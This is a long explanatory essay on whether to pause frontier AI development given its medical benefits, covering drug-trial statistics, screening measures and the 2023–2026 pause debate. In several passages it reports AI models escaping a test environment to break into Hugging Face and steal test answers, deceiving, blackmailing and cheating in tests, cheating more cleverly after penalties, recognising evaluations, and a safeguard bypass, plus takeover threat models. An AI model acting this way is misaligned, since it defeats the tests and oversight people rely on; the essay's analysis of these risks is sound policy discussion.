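# Managing AI risk while keeping its medical benefits: the arguments for and against pausing development

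## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people need thought, such as reading an X-ray, writing a program or answering a question in plain language. Drug companies use AI to look for new medicines, and hospitals use it to find disease earlier. The companies that build the most powerful systems also warn that their products could do enormous harm. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, then listed the ways it might go badly wrong. The question is whether society can have the medical benefits without accepting the worst of those risks, or whether both come from the same systems.

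The other half of the dispute is about whether to pause development. Some executives hold that developers can manage the dangers while work on drugs and diagnosis continues, so a pause would lead to patients' deaths and add little safety. Their opponents want development of the most capable systems to stop until somebody can show that it is safe, because a large enough disaster would kill the patients too. Whether a pause would help or hurt depends on how much medical progress relies on the most capable systems, how long a new drug takes to develop anyway, how likely a disaster is, and whether extra time would make it less likely.

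### Kinds of AI system

Developers build narrow AI for one kind of task. For example, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) can't interpret a blood test or draft a letter. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task. A familiar example is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and produces more of it. A doctor can use the same model to summarise a patient's notes and translate a leaflet.

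The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for an international summit in 2023, uses "frontier" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. For example, a biologist is using a frontier model when she has the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic search the literature, write the analysis code and propose the next experiment. Which models qualify changes as better ones are released. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but has long since been surpassed, so a ban on training models more capable than today's best would still leave hospitals with systems far stronger than any that existed then.

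Much of the case for a halt depends on the difference between narrow and general AI systems. The website Keep The Future Human argues that giving biologists and chemists powerful tools will speed up medicine without a machine that can replace biologists. It acknowledges that this route will take longer and that many designs lie between fully narrow and fully general. Campaigners most fear superintelligence, a type of AI that does not yet exist and would exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

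### The main risks

Amodei names three dangers. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, such as an engineered germ. Economic disruption means that AI upends jobs and incomes faster than people and governments can adjust.

"Catastrophic risk" here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. This worry applies far more to the first two than to the third. Researchers try to prevent loss of control through alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

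These dangers don't correspond neatly to types of system. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model meant to generate medicines could instead generate new biochemical weapons. The model was a narrow system, so a halt on frontier training would not have affected it.

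### Halt, pause and pacing

A halt stops the training of more capable frontier models, either indefinitely or until developers meet stated conditions. A pause is a halt with a planned end, weeks to years away. Pacing slows the growth of capability without stopping it, so that safety work can catch up.

Suppose a company plans to train three models next year, each more capable than the last. Under a halt, it trains none until it meets the conditions, and it might never meet them. Under a six-month pause starting in January, it resumes training in July. Under pacing, it might train two and use the extra time for testing and repairs. In all three cases, people keep using existing models.

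Amodei rejects a halt but supports pacing. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei counts every year of delay as a real loss. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He still wants the industry to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

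The position makes sense if the benefits come from continued progress and the risk falls when safety researchers get more time. For someone who thinks the risk stays roughly the same however carefully companies work, pacing does little more than delay a disaster. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice can make the risks very small. That seems a fair description of the opening of Amodei's essay, which plausibly explains why developers' choices affect the size of the risk and then moves quickly to how small it could become.

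In practice the words overlap. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety progress by January fell short. By the definitions above, that is a pause, but only of one training run at one company. Amodei rejects a stop to AI development as a whole.

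### How a medicine reaches patients

Claims about lives lost to delay depend on how drugs are developed, and most of that process comes after the stage where AI is most obviously useful.

Researchers begin with a target, usually a protein in the body whose activity seems to drive the disease. They then look for a molecule that changes what the target does, and adjust it until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and doesn't poison the patient. Tests on cells and then on animals give a first idea of safety and dose. Regulators allow a trial in people only after all this work, which commonly takes three to six years.

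Clinical trials come in three phases:

- **Phase 1** tests safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people, many of them healthy volunteers.
- **Phase 2** looks for the first signs of effect in patients, typically up to a few hundred.
- **Phase 3** seeks proof in large groups, often thousands of patients, whom researchers assign at random to the new drug or to a comparison such as the standard treatment.

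The company then submits its evidence to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the American industry's trade association, counted the outcomes of trials from 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). About 52% of drugs passed phase 1, 29% of those passed phase 2, 58% of those passed phase 3, and regulators approved 91% of those that remained. At those rates, about 79 of every 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. The successful ones took 10.5 years on average: 2.3 in phase 1, 3.6 in phase 2, 3.3 in phase 3 and 1.3 under review. These figures mostly predate molecules designed with AI, so they are a baseline for judging such molecules but don't predict how they will do.

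Drugs are more likely to fail in Phase 2 than in any other phase of clinical trials, often because they don't do enough against the disease. Choosing targets better might therefore help a great deal, whereas designing molecules faster won't help much if the target is wrong.

A drug that enters phase 1 at the end of 2026 would, at the average pace, reach patients around 2037. Delaying AI by a year would therefore cause few deaths in that same year by holding up new drugs. But if the delay sets back a drug's discovery by a year, and nothing later in the process makes up the time, patients still wait a year longer for it.

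### How researchers judge a screening test

Earlier diagnosis takes less time to achieve than new drugs, because a hospital can start using new software without waiting a decade for a drug to be developed. But the evidence for it is easier to misread. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, and a test can do well on one measure while showing no benefit to patients on another.

In an invented example, 10,000 women attend breast screening, and 80 of them have a cancer that a perfect test would find. The actual test flags 300 women, of whom 60 have cancer, and misses the other 20 cancers. Its detection rate is 6 per 1,000 women screened. The other 240 women flagged have false alarms, which lead to further scans, perhaps a biopsy, and weeks of worry.

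Some of those 20 will cause symptoms before the next screening round. Doctors call a cancer found between two rounds an interval cancer. The earlier screen often missed it, though some interval cancers are new and grow fast.

Flagging more women raises the detection rate but also causes more false alarms, so a claim that AI "finds more cancers" means little without the false-alarm rate. Even if that rate stays the same, extra detections can be misleading, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding them exposes women to surgery or drugs they did not need. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence, because those cancers caused symptoms between screenings.

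Deaths are the most important measure. Survival after diagnosis is a poor substitute, because earlier diagnosis can lengthen it without delaying death. A woman who will die of her cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do survives three years from diagnosis if a lump sends her to the clinic at 67, and eight if a scan finds the tumour at 62. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing death rates between groups with and without the new test. That takes very large trials and many years, so trials of recent AI systems tend to report detections, false alarms and interval cancers first.

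### The dispute since 2023

The public argument over a pause grew quickly after the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would develop shared, independently audited safety rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

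The request covered only certain training runs, not AI research in general, though it is often understood more broadly. Within days, the Future of Life Institute explained that systems already on the market could stay in use, so mammogram readers, drug-design programs and GPT-4 itself would have remained available. The institute suggested using a threshold on computing power, a rough proxy for a model's capability, to decide which training runs to pause. It also conceded that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months.

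No general pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause should fall. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that two months after the letter, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, without specifying what anyone should do about it.

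In October 2025 the campaigners changed their target. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a new statement from the same institute calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no end date and would lift only with broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and with strong public support. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), paired the demand with support for controllable AI tools in health and other fields. It also cited a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and only 5% backed unregulated development. The institute's president claimed from that last figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence,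 which is a stretch because a person can favour both regulation and the race. By September 2026 lawmakers in both Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test of their own hacking skills. Altman then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted it in full, with 1,224 signatures, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Simon Willison, who writes about software, later gave the count as 1,324.

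The employees feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so the headline of CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) overstates their request.

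OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. Its careful wording brought together people who disagree about a lot. In the comments that thezvi collected, one OpenAI employee rejected stopping and sided with "eliminating death and disease", while another thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. In an early tally that took staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, though senior researchers signed at a higher rate.

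In September 2026 Amodei went further than the letter by calling for the industry to slow down now, but said this "does not mean halting". His second essay and Anthropic's six-week delay followed on 30 November. That day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and said AI was already helping to find treatments for diseases.

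## The argument that risks can be managed while development continues

Altman and Brockman's remark that AI is already helping to find treatments gives one reason to keep building. Getting from there to the conclusion that a halt would be wrong takes four premises:

1. AI will bring large medical benefits.
2. Those benefits depend on the continued development of frontier models.
3. Developers and governments can keep the risks acceptably low in the meantime.
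4. Delay would cost more than it saves.

If all four claims are true, companies should keep training more capable models and fix problems as they find them. If any is false, only a weaker conclusion follows.

### What remains if a premise fails

If AI adds little to medicine, a pause in development would do patients little harm, and nobody could argue that it kills them. Companies would then need another reason to continue, and there may be good ones, such as economic growth or defence against hackers.

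AI might instead help medicine a great deal, but with nearly all of the help coming from existing models and narrow systems. In that case, a hospital that uses a narrow program to read mammograms would lose nothing if a company stopped training its next general-purpose model. The argument would still count against a ban on medical AI, but neither the 2023 open letter nor the proposed ban on superintelligence includes one.

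Even if the risks can't be kept low, the benefits are still worth having, which is a reason to keep any pause short and use it to make the systems safer. Another possible objection to a temporary pause is that extra time wouldn't reduce the danger. That objection doesn't apply to a permanent ban, which would avoid the danger altogether if governments could enforce it. Anyone who also opposes a permanent ban has to show that the risk is tolerable.

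Even when the risk is "acceptably low", the harm from delay still needs to be weighed against the risk it removes. In an invented example, a year's delay causes 100,000 deaths because medicines arrive later, but it cuts the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people from 1% to 0.9%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves 8 million lives on average, far more than the delay loses, even though many people would call a 1% risk low. On those numbers society should still build the systems, but later, with as much delay as the safety work needs, which is close to the case for pacing.

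### Versions that reject a general slowdown

Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI computing, until he resigned in November 2026, according to Nvidia's announcement. In mid-September he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that speed versus safety is a "false choice", Mint reported. He thinks companies should move as fast as they can, then stop and get it right if a product or the company itself seems out of control. He added that this needs no new laws because market forces are already at work, according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*.

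In an interview excerpt that CBS released on 18 September, Huang wanted the industry to go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* reports that he also ruled out shipping unsafe products. He put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) treats this as a shift from his earlier advice that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The shift looks smaller in light of what Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein five days later, that if labs have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He wants each company to stop when its own work is unsafe, without anyone slowing down as a general precaution.

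A rule about releases doesn't cover everything that can go wrong, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Huang told Klein that the incident exposed two engineering problems. He said testers have to isolate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), and developers have to specify which ways of reaching an objective are off limits. He also backed outside safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs to reverse that balance.

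Those percentages are Huang's own estimates, but if they are roughly right, they complicate his case. They suggest that a company can be both fast and safe if it works as Nvidia does, but that most AI labs don't yet work that way. Unless its budget grew a great deal, a lab that moved most of its effort into testing would probably also improve its models more slowly, which would itself be a form of pacing.

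Klein also asked about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, that AI has a 10% chance of destroying society. Huang called the estimate irresponsible and unscientific, and pointed out that Hinton had once advised against training more radiologists. That mistake is a fair reason to be wary of Hinton's forecasts, but it doesn't justify putting the risk at zero, which is also a forecast and a more extreme one. Huang's cut-off of 2030 also leaves out the risk in later years.

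Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has given reasons why companies would take enough care without new rules. According to Mint, he said publicly in September that labs risk "significant liability if their models cause harm", and that trust and alignment are becoming what sets models apart. For example, a firm that wants an AI agent to pay its invoices will avoid one that sometimes sends money to the wrong account, and it may sue the developer if that happens. Zuckerberg added that Meta had delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns. This is Meta's own account of its reasons, but it suggests that a company can hold back a product without waiting for its rivals.

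This incentive works best when the customer notices the harm and a court can put a price on it. It weakens as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A developer faces about the same threat from lawsuits whether an accident would bankrupt it or kill a hundred million people. Campaigners want a halt mainly because of accidents that could kill on that scale, and liability gives the least protection against those.

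Juan Londoño comes closest to defending all four premises in one place. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, published on 13 August by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) answered a letter in which US Senator Bernie Sanders asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a pause. Sanders had cited a Stanford team's use of AI to create new viruses as a danger. Londoño replied that the viruses attack bacteria, and that they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus of the same kind. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that drugs no longer cure. He concluded that a pause would stop such breakthroughs.

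The experiment is decent evidence that AI can help medicine, but much weaker evidence of how far a halt would set medicine back. The bacteria had become resistant to a virus, not to a drug, and a treatment would still have to go through clinical trials. Londoño doesn't say what kind of model the team used. If it was a narrow one, a halt on frontier training would not have stopped the work.

Londoño blames the incidents at Anthropic and Meta on testers who had mistakenly given models internet access. He concedes that the incident at OpenAI was more serious, but thinks the industry should learn from it and build better test environments.

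Londoño argues that it would be unfair to blame the products for the testers' failings. But people are responsible for keeping the risks low, so the testers' mistakes are evidence of how well they are doing it. He adds that delay would do harm outside medicine, because defenders need the best models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and a pause would let attackers catch up.

An early form of the argument came from Chris Gibson, chief executive of Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs. In 2023 he called the six-month pause proposed in an open letter "a little bit misguided", according to ZDNET's *Pharma CEO*. Recursion had five drug candidates in clinical trials, and Gibson didn't want companies like his to lose six months or a year. However, he was defending models "held in isolation to answer really specific questions", a fair description of narrow AI, which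 the pause would not have covered. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, signed the letter while advising Recursion, and Gibson's team noted that Bengio distinguishes dangerous uses of AI from useful ones such as healthcare.

Gibson thought that giving an algorithm uncontrolled access to the internet was riskier, and that near-term rules might address that risk. Three years later, the problem in the tests at Anthropic and Meta was accidental internet access.

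### Versions that accept a slowdown but not a halt

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and heads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a narrow AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. His confidence that people can deal with AI's risks is conditional. Hassabis and Manyika (2024), in *AI will help us understand very fabric of reality*, wrote that human ingenuity would solve AI's problems "with enough time and care". TIME reported that in April 2025 he spoke of AI's potential to conquer disease but also ranked AI among the world's "huge challenges". By June 2026 he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

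A month later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that he expects AI to speed up drug discovery and is confident that people can reduce the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He added that the field and wider society aren't currently meeting that condition. The essay appeared on 14 July, the same day as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

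He proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Labs would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Models below the frontier would be exempt, so most narrow medical programs would presumably not be delayed. A review before release would come too late to prevent an accident during training or early testing, like the one OpenAI disclosed later that month.

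Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, addressed that gap in Dublin on 14 October. He called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and warned that worse ones could follow within a couple of years, according to Mint's *'Early warning shots'*. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports that he wanted secure test environments, with help from experts in biological and nuclear safety. Like Londoño, he wants defenders to have powerful models early, but he would give them access before the general release and keep the option of slowing down. At the same summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the industry needed to get over its "allergy" to regulation, which conflicts with Huang's view that no new laws are necessary.

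Amodei's version of this argument changed during 2026. Early in the year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he judged that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He rejected the idea that AI can't turn on its makers, because developers had already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests. He also rejected the idea that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He thought this prediction treats a loose theory about incentives as proof and assumes that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, when real models pick up a mixture of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He wanted limited rules for the time being, and said that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent danger.

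By September Amodei thought the situation had changed, because AI was helping to build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He now thinks safety work can keep up only if capabilities grow more slowly. He still describes Anthropic's approach as a "middle way". In his view, refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He wants Anthropic to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals compete on safety too.

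That resembles Zuckerberg's claim about the market, but Amodei thinks commercial incentives can also make the risks worse, so he wants outside evaluators and, eventually, government support. Whether the middle way is careful enough depends on how large the remaining risk is, not on its position between two extremes.

The differences matter most when one company finds a problem and its rivals don't stop. Suppose a lab discovers that its new model can escape from its test environment, and a competitor plans to release a similar model in three weeks. Huang would have the lab withhold its model until engineers fixed it, and would ask nothing of the competitor unless its product was unsafe too. Hassabis would let a standards body slow both companies. Amodei would want the whole industry to have slowed down already, with evaluators inside each lab. All three would let companies keep training better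 models without first proving that those models are safe.

### Whether the speakers' interests matter

A halt would cost most of these speakers money. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use for training, while Meta, Google and Anthropic compete to build the models. Recursion announced a $50 million investment from Nvidia in July 2023, shortly before ZDNET published Gibson's objections to a pause. Even Amodei's call to slow down has been criticized as self-interested. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has.

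Warnings of danger can be profitable too. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than large ones. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Huang made a similar accusation in his CBS interview. Globes' *אפס אחוז שזה יקרה* reports that he advised people to read between the lines, because some companies that ask for new rules really want relief from existing ones. Dina reports that he told Klein it was new to him for the heads of companies to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules in order to slow down.

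Huang has a point about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. An agreement to slow down could violate it, and Amodei himself says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. But executives who sincerely feared a disaster would have to make the same request as executives who wanted a cartel, so we can't infer their motives from the request alone.

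Neither charge can show that an argument is unsound, which would require a false premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow. A person who profits from a claim may still be right. Critics also use the profit motive to explain both why AI executives play down the danger and why they play it up, so it doesn't help in deciding which account of the danger is true.

A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Anyone with the right training can check the published experiment on viruses and bacteria, so it makes little difference who brings it up. Huang's figure of zero comes without a calculation to check, so his stake in the answer is a good reason to give the figure less weight. The same applies to a company's rating of its own model's safety. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. One example is Huang's view that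 labs should close if they can't contain their experiments, since those labs buy Nvidia's chips.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and then warned that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", Mint reports. Anthropic's profits are a poor explanation for his warning, since he had already left the company. His resignation is evidence that he means what he says, though sincere people can be wrong about the size of a risk.

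Money can also influence the evaluators who check AI companies. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside these companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who are invested in the company. Supervisors also work inside banks, but Karpf points out that they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

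## The argument for halting development, and whether a halt could be enforced

Campaigners for a halt don't think that better-paid evaluators would solve the problem, because they doubt that anyone knows how to make the most capable future systems safe. They argue as follows:

1. Nobody can yet make a system far more capable than people reliably safe.
2. If such a system went wrong, people might never be able to put it right.
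3. Rivalry between companies and between countries keeps them from holding back voluntarily.
4. Development should therefore stop, under an agreement among states, until somebody shows that it is safe.

Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion holds only if states can enforce a halt, researchers use the time well, and the delay does less harm than it prevents.

### Why campaigners want to stop before the next models exist

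An automatic training process shapes a modern AI model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training tasks. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect developers to build superintelligence before they learn to control it, because developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that the developer tried to block, and models still find loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt.

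Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, adds that a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, and that developers can't yet rely on any available fix. Paul Christiano helped invent a key method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, which is a weaker demand than a halt.

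All this evidence comes from models weaker than the ones the premise is about. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expected that more capable models might understand instructions better and behave more predictably, so some of today's failures may disappear. Other problems seem to grow with capability. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour there proved little. The evidence supports the claim that nobody can yet show such a system to be safe, but it doesn't establish the much stronger claim that the system would be deadly.

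People recover from most disasters, but a system that could disempower humanity could also stop anyone from correcting the mistake, which is why Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. However, the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. These are large differences, so the incident is better evidence that a group of agents can get out of control than that it would try to seize power.

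A mistake might also be permanent for the more ordinary reason that models are easy to copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that normal training already leaves copies on many chips. A government that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A frontier model may also need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, since containing them afterwards would be far harder. This argument doesn't depend on anyone losing control of an AI, and applies equally to a model that would help a terrorist.

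Rivalry seems to limit restraint to weeks rather than prevent it entirely. Rodriguez explains that every week a company waits, its competitors can win over its customers, investors and best researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its rules in 2025 to let it relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If alignment takes years, no company can wait for it alone.

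Countries have the same problem on a longer timescale. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want an agreement that covers everyone.

### What each proposal would stop, and until when

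In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. They make the most sweeping demand, a worldwide ban that covers both computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns. They suggest that international monitoring might begin with anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

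The book's website has an example of the law they have in mind, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They offer it as an illustration because they aren't policymakers. Under *Article VIII*, a new international agency would sort restricted research into "Controlled" and "Banned". Restricted research includes designing better AI chips, finding better ways to make them, and developing approaches to AI other than machine learning. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research.

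Scher and colleagues worked out a fuller version for MIRI that limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so nobody could legally train a new model on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The agreement would exempt safe AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

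This halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending it open to debate but suggest several:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that the methods will work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A single, globally monitored project carries out further development.

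PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It calls the pause temporary but sets no end date. It proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, that would allow training only if developers could guarantee it was safe. Developers could release a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

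The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban until there is scientific agreement and public support, would stop less. A company could still train its next frontier model if that model fell short of superintelligence. Nobody can reliably predict what a training run will produce, so a government enforcing the ban would need a limit on something it can measure, such as computing power, which the statement doesn't set. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced one of the September 2026 bills to ban superintelligence, and Sanders introduced the other with Representative Greg Casar.

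Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called on 18 November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. During the pause, they could make those models more reliable and secure, and help repair weak points in critical infrastructure.

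Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but says the companies blocked them for years. He helped write one such bill, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025), he blamed the veto on pressure from Silicon Valley but credited Elon Musk with supporting the bill. He was then advising Musk's company xAI for $1 a year. According to the moderator of the November panel, Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before he spoke.

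The proposed conditions for ending a halt are vague, which is a serious weakness. Nobody can guarantee safety if that means certainty, and scientists could disagree for decades about whether they have a consensus. A much smaller case had a clear condition. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts how the US government suspended access to an Anthropic model after somebody demonstrated a way around its safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, and access returned in stages until the model was available worldwide again on 1 July. Officials could tell when the problem was fixed because they knew exactly what it was. For superintelligence, working out what to test is a large part of the unsolved problem.

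### If China carried on

The most common objection is that a halt would give the lead to someone less careful. In a September report on MyJoyOnline, a journalist wrote that everyone she spoke to expected rivals to continue if their own company paused. She compared this to the campaign for nuclear disarmament, in which nobody wanted to disarm first. Ed Zitron, who runs a research firm, told her that American models would be "captured in amber" while Chinese labs copied them through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

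This is a good argument against an American halt, and Scher and colleagues accept it. They propose an agreement led jointly by the United States and China. Both countries would sit on its executive council from the start, and each could use its own inspectors and intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance. Other states would join under pressure from the two powers, or in return for security and access to computing facilities.

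Whether China would keep such an agreement depends partly on what its leaders think they could gain by breaking it. If a country can build superintelligence and keep control of it, it does best by secretly continuing while its rival stops, so both sides have a reason to cheat. But if whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, building it first is worthless. Each country would then have little reason to cheat, though it would still want proof that the other had stopped, in case the other misjudged the danger. So the objection about China is much stronger for people who doubt the campaigners' first premise than for people who accept it.

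Neither government currently accepts the case for stopping. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face came to light, President Trump raised the possibility of more controls on AI, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, by mid-September he was saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and dismissing the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy. In November, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

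The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The blogger Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the essay's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. He also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but gives no source. The newspaper was objecting to a plan in which companies in democratic countries would coordinate first and bring in China later. MIRI's plan gives China an equal role from the start, so the same complaint would have less force against it, though Beijing might still not agree to it.

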